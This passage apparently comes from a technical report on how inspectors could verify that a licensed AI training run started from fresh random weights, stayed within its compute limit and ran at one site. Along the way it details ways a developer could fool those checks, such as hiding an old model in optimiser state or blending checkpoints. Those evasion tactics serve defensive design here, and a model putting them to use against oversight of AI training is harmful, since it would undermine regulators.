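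W0 reveals little, because it consists of random numbers in a layout that the developer has already declared. The inspector can therefore do this work in its own office, and the developer and a third party can repeat it on machines that they trust. For checks that need more computing power, Cankaya suggests a small trusted device that hands the work to a fast untrusted machine without revealing the expected answer, so the fast machine cannot simply copy it. An inspector could use the same method to regenerate W0 on rented chips.

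The two results have to match in every bit, which is difficult in practice. Many initialisation schemes draw weights from a bell curve, usually with formulas that involve logarithms and cosines, whose last digit can differ between chips or software versions. A single different digit changes the whole hash, so an honest developer would fail the check. The licence should therefore name a method that gives the same bits everywhere, such as one using whole-number arithmetic and a fixed table.

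Hashing each weight matrix separately also helps, because a mismatch would then show which matrix differs. The Llama model has 884 large matrices (seven in each of its 126 layers, one for the input and one for the output). The inspector could look at the numbers in the mismatched matrix and easily distinguish a rounding difference of one part in ten million from a matrix that came from another model.

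A match is very strong evidence that the hashed weights contain nothing learned. A 256-bit seed allows 2^256 different versions of W0, while at 32 bits per weight there are about 2^13,000,000,000,000 possible weight files. The generator can produce only a tiny fraction of these files, and nobody could expect to find a trained model among the ones it can produce. In Choi and colleagues' protocol, the inspector rejects the whole training record if W0 does not match the seed.

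A developer might instead look for a seed from which honest training would produce a model it already owns, so that it could present the old model as the result of the new run. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is infeasible for ordinary deep networks. Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's behaviour. A Llama layer has 53,248 hidden units, and the number of ways to order them has more than 228,000 digits. Training is equally likely to end at any of these orderings, so the chance that it ends at the old model's ordering is negligible.

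The argument assumes that training from different starting weights leads to final weights that are far apart, and the paper acknowledges that this sometimes fails. A model with a single linear layer, for example, ends up with nearly the same weights from any start. A joint seed makes the search harder still, because the developer gets only one draw and cannot try several candidates.

The comparison covers only the weights that the developer's machines hashed. The checks on continued training address whether the first training step used those weights and whether the developer later replaced them.

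### Testing only the distribution

An inspector without the seed can still test whether the starting weights look random. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) includes such a test in its method for proving that someone trained a model. The developer states which distribution each layer's starting weights came from, choosing from a public list of common schemes. The inspector then applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard check of whether a set of numbers fits a given distribution.

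For any value x, let F(x) be the share of weights that should lie below x under the claimed distribution, and let Fₙ(x) be the share of the n actual weights that do. The test measures the largest gap between the two:

D = max |Fₙ(x) − F(x)|

The inspector uses D and n to compute a p-value, the probability that truly random weights would show a gap at least this large. Jia and colleagues reject the starting weights if the p-value for any layer falls below 0.01.

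The test was tried on two image classifiers. ResNet-20, which sorted pictures into 10 classes, failed the test after 7 updates on average, when its accuracy was 10.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. ResNet-50, which had 100 classes, failed after one update, when its accuracy was 1.1%, compared with 1% for guessing. Full training took 200 passes through the data, with 390 updates per pass, so the test detected training long before the models had learned anything useful.

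The test would be even more sensitive in a large language model. A feed-forward matrix in the Llama model has about 872 million weights, so a gap of only 0.000055 is enough for rejection at the 0.01 level. The 16-bit format common in training rounds many slightly different values to the same number, which creates larger gaps of roughly 0.0005 to 0.001. Genuine random weights would therefore fail unless the inspector rounded the reference distribution in the same way.

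Testing many matrices also produces false alarms. With a cut-off of 0.01 for each of 884 matrices, an honest developer would get about nine on average, and almost certainly at least one. Jia and colleagues suggest a stricter cut-off when layers are not independent, but independent layers need one too. The usual correction divides 0.01 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00001 for each matrix.

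An inspector can fix both of these problems. A more serious weakness is that the test ignores where each value sits, although a network stores what it has learned in the arrangement of its weights. A developer can take an old matrix, draw the same number of fresh random values, and put them in the old order, with the smallest random value where the smallest old weight was, and so on:

| Position | Old trained weight | Fresh random value | Random values in the old order |
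|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −1.4 | 0.05 | −0.8 |

The last two columns contain the same four numbers, so the test gives the same result for both. But the last column has a large positive value in position 1 and a large negative value in position 4, as the old model did. In a real matrix, trained weights often roughly follow a bell curve already, so this would probably preserve much of what the model had learned. A little further training could repair some of the damage.

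An inspector could add tests for patterns between weights, but a developer could then look for a disguise that passes those too. Choi and colleagues also argue that statistical checks are loose enough for a developer to choose "random" starting weights close to a model it wants to end up with, and they cite a published attack that does this. Regeneration leaves the developer no such choice, because it fixes the value and position of every weight.

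The distribution test is still useful for runs that began before the licensing system, when nobody recorded a seed. Failing the test would be good evidence that the starting weights are not what the developer says they are, but passing would mean little if the developer had a reason to prepare for it.

### The optimiser state

Correct starting weights don't help if the developer can hide an old model alongside them. The optimiser state is large enough to hold one, because in the Llama model it contains 810 billion numbers.

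At each step, the common optimiser Adam changes a weight roughly as follows:

new weight = weight − η × m / √v

Here m and v are the running averages of the gradients and of their squares, and η is the step size. (The full formula has some correction factors, which a cheating developer could allow for.) Suppose a starting weight is 0.01, the same weight in the old model is 0.03, and η is 0.0001. If the developer sets v to 1 and m to −200 before the first step, the new weight is 0.01 + 0.0001 × 200 = 0.03. The first gradient hardly matters next to numbers this large. By doing the same for every weight, the developer could turn a perfectly random W0 into the old model in one step, with the declared training program unchanged.

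This is easy to prevent because both averages should be zero everywhere. The inspector can compute the hash of 3.24 TB of zeros in advance and compare it with the hash of the optimiser state, or have a program search the state for nonzero values.

The check should cover everything else that the training program carries from one step to the next. For example, complete checkpoints in *ReplayAudit* (2026), an auditing method for fine-tuning, contain the trainable weights, Adam's averages and step counters, the step-size schedule, the state of the random-number generators and the current position in the data. On the first day, the counters should be at zero and the data position at the beginning. Some training programs also keep a smoothed copy of the weights or a store of postponed updates. These are as large as the model and could hide a trained model just as well as the weights could, so the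 declared code has to show what they contain at the start.

### The first loss

The cheapest check uses a number that every training program prints. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and for a single token it is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right answer. An untrained model has no reason to favour any token. With the Llama vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, each gets a probability of about 1/128,256, and the loss is

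−ln(1/128,256) = ln 128,256 ≈ 11.8

A well-trained language model has a loss near 2, so if a developer simply loaded an old checkpoint, the low loss on the first line of the log would reveal it.

The figure of 11.8 is exact only if the model gives every token the same score, as it does when the output layer starts at zero. Random output weights produce random scores, and if these follow a bell curve with variance σ², the expected loss rises to about ln 128,256 + σ²/2, which is 12.3 for a variance of 1. If the output weights had a standard deviation of 0.02, a common choice in smaller models, the variance in a model as wide as Llama would be about 6.6 and the first loss about 15, which would lead an inspector who expected 11.8 to suspect an honest developer.

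It is safer to run the regenerated W0 on a sample from the first batch and compare the loss with the developer's figure for the same text. This takes about 8 × 10^14 operations for a thousand tokens, or a few seconds on one H100 once the weights are loaded.

A first loss of 2 or 3 would be close to proof of a violation, but a first loss of 11.8 is, on its own, only weak evidence that the weights are fresh. A developer can keep an old model and replace only its output layer with random numbers. That layer has 2.1 billion weights, about 0.5% of the total, but the model needs it to turn what it has learned into predictions, so the loss would start near 11.8. The loss would then probably fall much faster than in a run that started from fresh weights, because the model would mainly have to relearn its last layer.

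## Checking that training continued from those weights

A developer can pass every check on the starting weights and then train from different ones. It could generate W0 from the joint seed, let the inspector compare the hashes, and then load an old checkpoint from a portable drive. The approved file would still be correct, but the finished model would not have been trained from it. The inspector therefore also needs evidence that the first training step started from W0 and that each later step started from the weights the previous step produced.

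Repeating the whole run would provide this evidence, but for the Llama model it would take another 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did this for every run would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Researchers have instead looked for ways to repeat only a small part of a run and make it hard to fake the record of the rest.

### The training transcript

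An inspector needs a record that Shavit calls a training transcript. It consists of the developer's code and settings, the training data in the order it was used, and a series of checkpoints with their optimiser states. Anyone with the transcript can start from one checkpoint, train on the recorded data, and see whether they reach the next checkpoint.

If Meta had kept a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the checkpoints would have split the Llama run into about 1,000 segments of roughly 1.6 hours each. At 5 TB apiece, the checkpoints would have filled about 5 petabytes, or 2% of Meta's storage system.

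During the run, the inspector needs only hashes. At the end of each segment, the developer hashes the new checkpoint and adds it to a chain:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(checkpoint i))

The chain begins with the hashes of W0 and the all-zero optimiser state, which the inspector has already checked. Each value in the chain depends on all the earlier ones, so a developer that later wanted to replace checkpoint 300 would have to change every value from c₃₀₀ onwards, and the inspector already holds those. The last checkpoint also has to match the model that the developer releases, because otherwise the developer could keep an accurate record of one model and sell another.

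The chain establishes the order and timing of the files but not their origin, so a developer can hash an old model as checkpoint 301. The inspector has to repeat the training between checkpoints 300 and 301 to tell whether checkpoint 301 is genuine.

### Repeating a segment

Re-execution, as this is known, takes four steps:

1. The inspector waits until the developer has handed over the hashes, then draws some segment numbers at random.
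2. For each segment, the developer supplies the checkpoints at both ends and the data in between. A program checks all of these against the hashes.
3. The program loads the earlier checkpoint and runs the declared code on the declared data for 1,000 steps.
4. The program compares the weights it reaches with the later checkpoint.

The draw has to come after the hashes, because a developer that knew in advance which segments would be drawn could train honestly in those and cheat in all the others.

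Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning, which is based on re-execution, mainly for disputes over who owns a model. Its main practical difficulty, which they also measured, is that repeating the same training on the same data rarely produces exactly the same weights.

### Hardware noise

Chips round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds 0.4 again and ends at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, and rounds to 101. An AI chip splits each calculation among thousands of parallel threads and often adds their results in whatever order they finish. The differences are tiny, but they grow because each training step builds on the last.

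When Jia and colleagues repeated the full training of a small image classifier with the same starting weights and data order, the final weights were almost as far from those of the first run as an unrelated model's weights would be (0.955 of that distance). When they repeated single steps, the error was about 0.001 of that distance. An inspector therefore has to check a run in short segments and allow for small differences in each.

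Choi and colleagues measure the error relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

error = ‖W′ᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ average of ‖W′ᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ and ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖

Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the recorded checkpoints, W′ᵢ is the inspector's result, and ‖…‖ is the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers. If the weights moved by 10 units and the inspector's result is 0.1 units from the recorded checkpoint, the error is about 1%. The inspector can find a sensible limit for the error by repeating a few segments several times and measuring how much the results vary.

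The alternative is to remove the noise by forcing the chips to add in a fixed order. The inspector can then compare hashes and needs no tolerance. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, measured how much this slows training on eight H100s, using a language model with 7 billion weights. Each step took 1.6% longer with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192. Most of the delay came from one part of the backward pass.

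Large runs would probably lose more performance. In the Llama run, the eight chips in each server split individual matrix multiplications between them and had to add up their partial results in every layer. Existing ways to keep those additions in a fixed order reduce the bandwidth between the chips by 64–89%, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. They think custom software could avoid most of this loss, but they haven't built it.

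Even with a fixed order, chips occasionally make mistakes that nobody notices. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours and estimate 100 to 1,000 errors in a run of Llama's size. If these errors were spread at random over 1,000 segments, roughly 10% to 60% of an honest developer's segments would fail an exact comparison. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove cheating, but it should prompt a check of how large the difference is and at which step it first appeared.

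### What a repeated segment reveals about other sites

Re-execution also helps to enforce the one-site condition. In the earlier example of a run split between four sites, the developer has a licence for 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and declares only the 3.9 trillion tokens that its own site processes. Every checkpoint then reflects data that the transcript leaves out, so an inspector who repeats any segment with the declared data will not reproduce the recorded checkpoint.

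Choi and colleagues simulated undeclared training data with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. To one segment they added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more data of a different kind, computer code. In both cases the weights moved noticeably further during that segment than during its neighbours, and repeating the segment with only the declared data led to different weights. In the four-site example, the undeclared data would be 300% of the declared data.

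However, re-execution doesn't show where the developer did the computation. If the developer declares all 15.6 trillion tokens and hides only that three quarters of the work happened elsewhere, every segment will match. The transcript will then give the correct compute total, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which reveals the violation if the developer has the smaller licence. But a developer licensed for the full amount could break the one-site condition in this way. The timing of the hashes gives some protection, because 4,096 chips need about 6.4 hours for a segment that 16,384 chips finish in 1.6 hours. For more protection than that, the inspector has to watch the site's connections.

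### How many segments to repeat

If m of N segments are false and the inspector repeats n of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ

For 1,000 segments and 20 audits, this gives:

| What the developer does | False segments | Chance that 20 audits find one |
|---|---|---|
| Loads an old model once | 1 | 2% |
| Gets help from other sites for 1% of the run | 10 | 18% |
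| Gets help from other sites for 10% of the run | 100 | 88% |
| Gets help from other sites throughout | 1,000 | 100% |

Twenty audits use about 2% of the original training compute. They are more than enough to catch a developer that trains at several sites for most of the run, but they would rarely catch one that swaps in an old model once. All the training before and after the swap is genuine, so only one segment is false. To have a 90% chance of finding it, the inspector would have to repeat 900 of the 1,000 segments.

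Shorter segments make help from other sites easier to detect. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the run has 10,000 segments, and auditing 200 of them takes the same amount of computation as auditing 20 did before. If other sites help for 1% of the run, the chance of finding a false segment rises from 18% to 87%. The extra checkpoints require ten times as much storage, about 50 petabytes. The chance of catching a single swap stays at 2%, because it depends only on how much of the run the inspector repeats.

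### Checks that cover every segment

The inspector needs another way to find a single swap, and several cheap tests can point to the right segment.

The simplest precaution is to always repeat the first few segments. The weights and the loss change fastest there, so a swap is easiest to hide. An early swap is also the most useful to the developer, because a swap halfway through throws away half of the new run. Repeating the first ten segments takes 1% of the training compute and establishes, to within the noise, that the real run started from W0.

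After that, the inspector can measure the loss at every checkpoint on the same sample of text. With a million tokens per checkpoint, this takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP for the whole Llama run, or 0.002% of the training compute. Loading an old model is mostly useful only if it is better than the current one, and then the loss would drop suddenly. A developer could hide the drop by first damaging the old model so that its loss fits the curve, then letting further training repair it. The loss would then probably fall unusually fast in the following segments, giving the inspector a reason to repeat them.

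An inspector can also check how far the weights move in each segment. Honest training moves them in many small steps, so swapping in another model's weights causes an unusually large jump. Jia and colleagues therefore have the inspector repeat the segments with the largest changes. When Choi and colleagues joined the first half of one GPT-2 run to the second half of another, the distance spiked at the join.

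A developer can flatten the spike by inventing intermediate checkpoints that blend the two models, for example 90% of one and 10% of the other, then 80% and 20%. Choi and colleagues found that well-chosen blends can also hide the join in the loss curve. But each blend adds another false segment, so if a developer needs 100 blends to make the change look normal, 20 random audits have an 88% chance of finding at least one of these segments.

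Choi and colleagues also designed a test that exposes blends without repeating any training. It relies on the fact that a model remembers the text it has just seen slightly better than text it has never seen. For a piece of text d and a checkpoint W, they define

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

In an honest run, memorisation of a segment's data is highest at the checkpoint right after that segment and then slowly fades. A blended checkpoint does not show this peak, because it was not trained on the data the transcript lists. After a swap, the new model also shows no memorisation of data from the segments before the swap.

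A variant of the test estimates how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The inspector measures how much the memorisation of each piece of text rose during the segment, and finds the median rise for unseen text. Half of any skipped text should fall below that median. If only 10% of the segment's declared data falls below it, the developer can have skipped at most about 20% of that data.

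Running these tests on 1% of the data in every segment takes about 1.3% of the original training compute, according to Choi and colleagues. For the Llama run, that would be about 21 hours on the full cluster. They tried the tests on GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and on published models with up to a billion. The effect became clearer as the models grew, which is encouraging for a model 400 times larger, but it weakened towards the end of training, when the steps are smaller. The tests also cannot reveal extra data, because the inspector can only test text they know about. A developer could therefore add a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments and pass all of these tests, unless the inspector happened to repeat one of those segments.

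### Forged transcripts

Proof-of-learning was designed to stop a fairly weak opponent, such as a thief who has the finished model but no record of its training and wants to spend less on a forgery than honest training would cost. A licensed developer is a much stronger opponent because it has the real transcript and might pay twice the cost of the run to hide a violation. Shavit calls the harder problem of catching such a developer "proof-of-training-transcript" and leaves it open. Other researchers soon forged transcripts that passed the tests used in early proof-of-learning schemes.

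The best defence is to leave the developer few choices once the run has started, for example by deriving the seed and the data order from a hash of the dataset. Choi and colleagues report that this rule, combined with their other tests, defeats all the attacks published up to then. They do not claim to have proved that it defeats every possible one.

Inspectors can also keep some of their tests secret. The developer has to commit to its transcript before it knows how they will examine it. Shavit compares this secrecy to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which does not disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

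A forger might also keep the honest transcript of a small decoy run while most of the chips train something else. To prevent this, Shavit wants the chips' built-in software to hash the weights in their memory at random moments. At his example rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days, each chip would record about seven over the 67 days of the Llama run. Each snapshot would have to match the weights the transcript gives for that moment. Chips in the decoy run would pass, but any chip that had worked on the hidden model would hold evidence of it. This requires chips that run only approved software, and a way for that software to identify which part of the memory holds the weights.

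### Settling a disagreement

When a segment doesn't match, the developer may blame the inspector's machines. A court or a neutral expert could repeat the segment, but that would take another 1.6 hours on the full Llama cluster. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to narrow such a dispute to a much smaller calculation. The method was designed for customers who pay another company to train a model and later suspect that the company did the job badly.

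Each side repeats the training and stores hashes of the weights in a hash tree. It joins each pair of hashes and hashes the result, then does the same with the new hashes until only one, called the root, is left. If the two roots match, all the weights match. If they differ, the two sides compare the hashes one level down, follow the branch that differs, and repeat until they find the last point in training where their weights matched.

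For a segment of 1,000 steps, this takes about ten comparisons, because each one halves the number of steps in question. The neutral expert then repeats only one step, which took the Llama cluster about six seconds. If both sides also hash the results of each operation, the search can continue inside the step. It would end at one operation, such as a matrix multiplication that a single chip can redo in about a minute.

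All this works only if honest calculations agree in every bit, but the company that trained the model and the auditor may own different chips, which can give slightly different results. Srivastava and colleagues had both sides calculate with more digits than the model needs and round the result after each operation, which removes most of these differences. Some remain when a result is very close to a rounding boundary. For example, if one chip gets 0.4999999 and another gets 0.5000001, the results round to 0 and 1. The company therefore records which way it rounded in these close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

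They used this method to reproduce training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip, for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a GPT-2 model with 117 million. They estimate that proof-of-learning would need more than 140 times as much storage to reach a low error rate, and would still make some errors. But calculating with extra digits would be very expensive in a large run, since an H100 is more than ten times slower at 32 bits than at 16. For the Llama model, using the same type of chip as the developer would be much cheaper for the inspector.

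### Who holds the secrets

Re-execution requires the real weights, data and code. These are among the developer's most valuable assets, and few companies would hand them to a regulator. Under a treaty, a state would be even less willing to hand them to a rival.

Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides have examined, with no outside connection or permanent storage. The cluster checks that the developer's files match the hashes the inspector brings, repeats the chosen training segments, and outputs only "passed" or "failed", so the inspector never sees the weights or documents. The cluster can also run other tests, such as measuring the loss at each checkpoint.

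For the Llama run, a trusted cluster of 1,024 H100s, one sixteenth the size of the original, would need about 26 hours for each segment and about three weeks for 20. If the inspector wants an exact match, the smaller cluster must also add up the gradients in the same order as the original did, even though it has fewer groups of chips to compute them. Shavit suggests keeping one trusted cluster for each type of chip.

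For a national licence, it may be enough to disconnect part of the developer's hardware after the run and have the inspector install the software. The files would then never leave the building. The inspector could check for a rigged machine by including a few segments with altered data, because a machine that always reports "passed" would pass those too.

Attestation could make even this unnecessary, because the developer would repeat the segments on its own and the chips would sign a statement about the program they ran. But Srivastava and colleagues note that the protected mode slows the chips down, and that the security guarantees no longer hold if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one chip. Shavit doubts that attestation can withstand an owner with unlimited physical access, although he expects most tampering to leave damage that an inspector can find. Attestation therefore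 seems adequate for routine checks on a company that inspectors also visit, but too weak to be the only check between rival states.

### Proving a step without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a trusted cluster. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Here, the statement would be "I hold weights and data with these hashes, and the declared training step turns the first checkpoint into the second."

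Until recently, such proofs seemed to need too much computing to be practical for large models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself. The fastest system they found needed up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed one input, and that proof didn't cover any training. Existing systems also replace the chips' rounded arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one that took place.

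Their own design, published in June 2026, avoids most of the overhead by proving only random samples of each calculation. They calculated its overhead for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

**Commitments.** Before the run, the developer publishes

h = H(H(specification) ‖ root(data) ‖ root(W0))

The specification describes one training step in full, including the layers, the number format and the order of additions. The inspector sees only the specification's hash. The roots come from hash trees, so the developer can later reveal a few hashes along one branch to prove that a particular document or weight belongs to the committed set.

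During the run, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results in each of the 126 layers at every step and add the hashes to a chain. Network taps hash the traffic between servers, so the developer can't make up a consistent record of calculations that never happened. The inspector commits to a secret random number before the run and reveals it only when the chain is complete. That number determines which steps and results the developer has to prove.

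**Sampling.** Most of the work in training consists of matrix multiplications, C = A × B. Each entry of C is a sum of products:

Cᵢⱼ = Aᵢ₁B₁ⱼ + Aᵢ₂B₂ⱼ + … + AᵢₙBₙⱼ

The developer repeats the chosen step on its ordinary chips, which takes little computation. It then proves that 4,605 randomly chosen entries of C follow from the committed A and B, including the rounding of each addition. If 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.99^4,605, or about 10^−20. Proving only this sample takes roughly 100,000 times less computation than proving every entry.

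The first proof, called the **genesis proof**, covers the first training step. After the developer has published h, the inspector picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer trains for one step on those items, starting from W0, and proves that the items belong to the dataset, that the step followed the specification, and that the result is the first link in the chain. The developer can't prepare this step in advance because it doesn't know which items the inspector will pick. Proving a full step takes about 7 hours on 1,024 chips and costs about $14,000, though a smaller batch would cost about $1,000.

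The genesis proof ties the committed W0 to the first step, but it does not show that W0 is random, so a developer that committed to an old model as W0 would pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave the origin of W0 to a later version. An inspector can check it by regenerating W0 from the joint seed and computing its root, as in the previous section. The published formula for h also leaves out the optimiser state, so the inspector should have the developer add the root of an all-zero state.

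Later in the run, the inspector can ask for step proofs of different sizes. Proving a single operation takes about 20 seconds on 1,024 chips and costs about $12. Proving the forward or backward pass through one layer takes about two minutes and costs $60. A mix of more than 10,000 proofs, most of them small, would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget.

The developer must be able to recover the weights at any step the inspector picks. The design keeps the last 100 sets of weights, which take up 81 TB. At the Llama run's pace, those 100 steps cover only ten minutes. For an older step, the developer has to repeat the training from a saved checkpoint, and the result must match the original bit for bit.

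**The compute counter.** Each step proof also updates a running total:

F(t) = F(t−1) + FLOP in step t, with F(t) ≤ the licensed limit

One Llama training step takes about 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP, so a licence for 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would run out after about 244,000 steps. After that, the developer could no longer produce a valid proof.

A developer could still try to hide computing by training a larger model than it declared, by taking extra steps, or by using extra data. A larger model would not fit the committed weights, and the network taps would count more exchanges than the chain has steps. If the developer uses α times as much data as it declared, each random check of the input has a 1/α chance of landing on declared data. The chance that Q checks expose the extra data is therefore

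P = 1 − α^(−Q)

If a run uses four times the declared data, as in the four-site example, four checks have a 99.6% chance of detecting the excess. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking only the compute total would cost $15,000–25,000 per run.

Like re-execution, the proofs can easily miss a single false step. An inspector who samples 1,000 of the Llama run's million steps has a 0.1% chance of catching a swap made in one step. Tests of the loss curve and the size of the weight changes would help find the right step, but they need access to the checkpoints, which this design is meant to keep private. The inspector would still need a trusted cluster for those tests, or further proofs that nobody has designed yet.

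Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the system would add 2–10% to the cost of training and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. They measured only the part of this overhead that comes from fixing the order of additions, on a model one fifty-eighth the size of Llama. The other figures are design targets. They list 13 open problems and consider one especially risky, which is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in the chips' own arithmetic. Nobody has yet done this, even for a model with a million weights. If it is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

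The design also covers only dense models in their first phase of training, at a single site. The single-site limit wouldn't matter under a licence that allowed only one site. The other two limits matter more, because many leading models are mixtures of experts and developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning. For a mixture of experts, the developer would also have to commit at every step to which parts of the model processed each token, and prove that they did. For reinforcement learning, the developer would have to record the random numbers behind each of the model's attempts at a task and prove that the committed weights produced the attempt.

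## Checking that no other data centre takes part

Repeating parts of a run doesn't show where the computing happened, so the inspector also has to watch what enters and leaves the declared site. How easily the inspector can spot updates from another site depends largely on their size, which researchers have greatly reduced since 2023.

### Sharing every step

The usual way to split a training run is data parallelism, which Meta used between groups of chips inside one building. It also works between sites if they average their gradients at every step to keep their copies of the model identical.

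A gradient for the Llama model is as large as the model itself, 810 GB at 16 bits per number. In the simplest layout, each site sends its gradient to a central machine and gets the average back. If the exchange between sites stretches Meta's six-second steps to ten seconds, each site sends and receives

6,480 gigabits ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 650 gigabits a second

for the whole run. An office internet connection could not carry this, but large companies own networks that can. According to *multicluster training*, a page of notes on the practice, Microsoft says the network between its AI data centres carries up to 400 terabits a second, about 600 times as much. Google trained Gemini in this way across several sites, with a full copy of the model in each group of 4,096 chips.

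NVIDIA tested the method on a model with 340 billion weights, using two data centres about 1,000 km apart with about 1,500 chips in each. Training ran at over 96% of the speed it reached in a single data centre. With enough fibre, Meta could probably have split the Llama run between two cities with little loss of speed.

### Sharing every few hundred steps

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then work out how far their weights have moved on average:

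Δ = average over all sites of (W_old − W_site)

W_old is the set of weights that all sites shared after the last exchange, and W_site is the set one site has reached since. A second optimiser updates the shared weights using Δ as the gradient, and every site continues from the result. Suppose one weight was 0.50 and four sites have moved it to 0.52, 0.55, 0.51 and 0.54. Then Δ is −0.03, and in the simplest version the new shared value is 0.53, the average of the four. DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from earlier exchanges, which gives a much better model.

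If the sites exchange updates every 500 steps, each still sends 810 GB, but only once every 83 minutes. Each site's average sending rate falls from 650 gigabits a second to 1.3.

This lowers the model's quality, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the loss is small even with 500 steps between exchanges, but it grows with the number of sites. With eight sites, it was about as bad as dividing the training compute by 1.5. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) reports hardly any loss with eight groups of chips, in models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights. These models are much smaller than Llama, so a developer who split a Llama-sized run would be taking some risk of ending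 up with a worse model.

Later versions of DiLoCo are harder to notice. The original method leaves the link between sites idle for long periods, then sends data in one burst. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the model into pieces and sends them at staggered times while training continues, which replaces the burst with a steady trickle. Decoupled DiLoCo (Google, April 2026) also lets the sites train without staying synchronised. A central program collects pieces from whichever sites are ready and can continue with only one of them. In one test, Douillard and colleagues varied the number of chip groups between 4 and 16 to imitate using spare chips that are free only at certain times of day. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies of the model stay slightly different after each exchange. An inspector therefore can't rely on finding a regular pattern in the traffic.

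### Smaller updates

Sites can also send fewer bits for each weight. When Douillard and colleagues cut the updates from 16 bits per value to 4, the model's loss rose by only 0.09%. With 2 bits it rose by 32%, which made the model useless.

However, 2 bits can be enough if the sites keep track of the changes they leave out. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-weight model that volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections. In each block of 4,096 weights, a participant sent only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. The participant stored the remaining changes and added most of their value to the next update, so a small change that kept recurring would eventually be sent. This averages about 0.22 bits per weight. An update takes about 2 GB for this model, and would take about 11 GB instead of 810 GB for the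 Llama model.

The participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, or 30 steps, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. (The paper assumes an upload speed of 110 megabits a second, at which 2 GB would take more than two minutes, so some of them presumably had faster connections.)

It is unclear how far developers can compress training updates. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training between sites connected by long-distance fibre. A tiny network of 22,000 weights needed about 5 bits per value when trained to the end, while a small language model did well with 1 bit per value early in training. Nobody has measured how many bits per value a large model needs late in training. With private fibre, a developer has little need to compress the updates. By Reddy's figures, one wavelength of light in a 1,000 km fibre could carry a complete 5-bit update for the Llama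 model in less than three seconds.

### The largest runs so far

Large companies rarely publish how they connect their sites, so the best-documented examples are public runs over the internet:

| Run | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | What participants exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 8-bit updates every 100 steps |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Compressed updates at every step |
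| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 0.22 bits per weight every 30 steps |
| Llama 3.1 405B, for comparison | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Full gradients at every step, inside one building |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens. But the Llama 3.1 run used about 80 times as much compute as the Covenant-72B run.

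Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a demonstration in which a network of 48 single chips in five American data centres trained a model with 100 billion weights for about two days. The run processed 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth as many as Covenant-72B, a smaller model. No participant held the whole model. Each chip held a sixteenth of it and passed its intermediate results to the next chip, compressed from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB. An inspector who looked only for traffic the size of a whole model could miss this kind of sharing.

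Google has also tested Decoupled DiLoCo over real distances, training a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions over links of 2–5 gigabits a second (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Training was more than 20 times faster than with ordinary data parallelism over the same links.

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models. It thought the main obstacle was collecting enough chips and expected bandwidth to be manageable. A licensed developer that owns several data centres already has the chips, so it could probably do larger runs than these public ones.

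### Why a quiet cable proves little

For the Llama run, the traffic that each site sends depends on the method as follows:

| What each site sends | Size | How often | Average traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradients at every step | 810 GB | 10 seconds | 650 gigabits a second |
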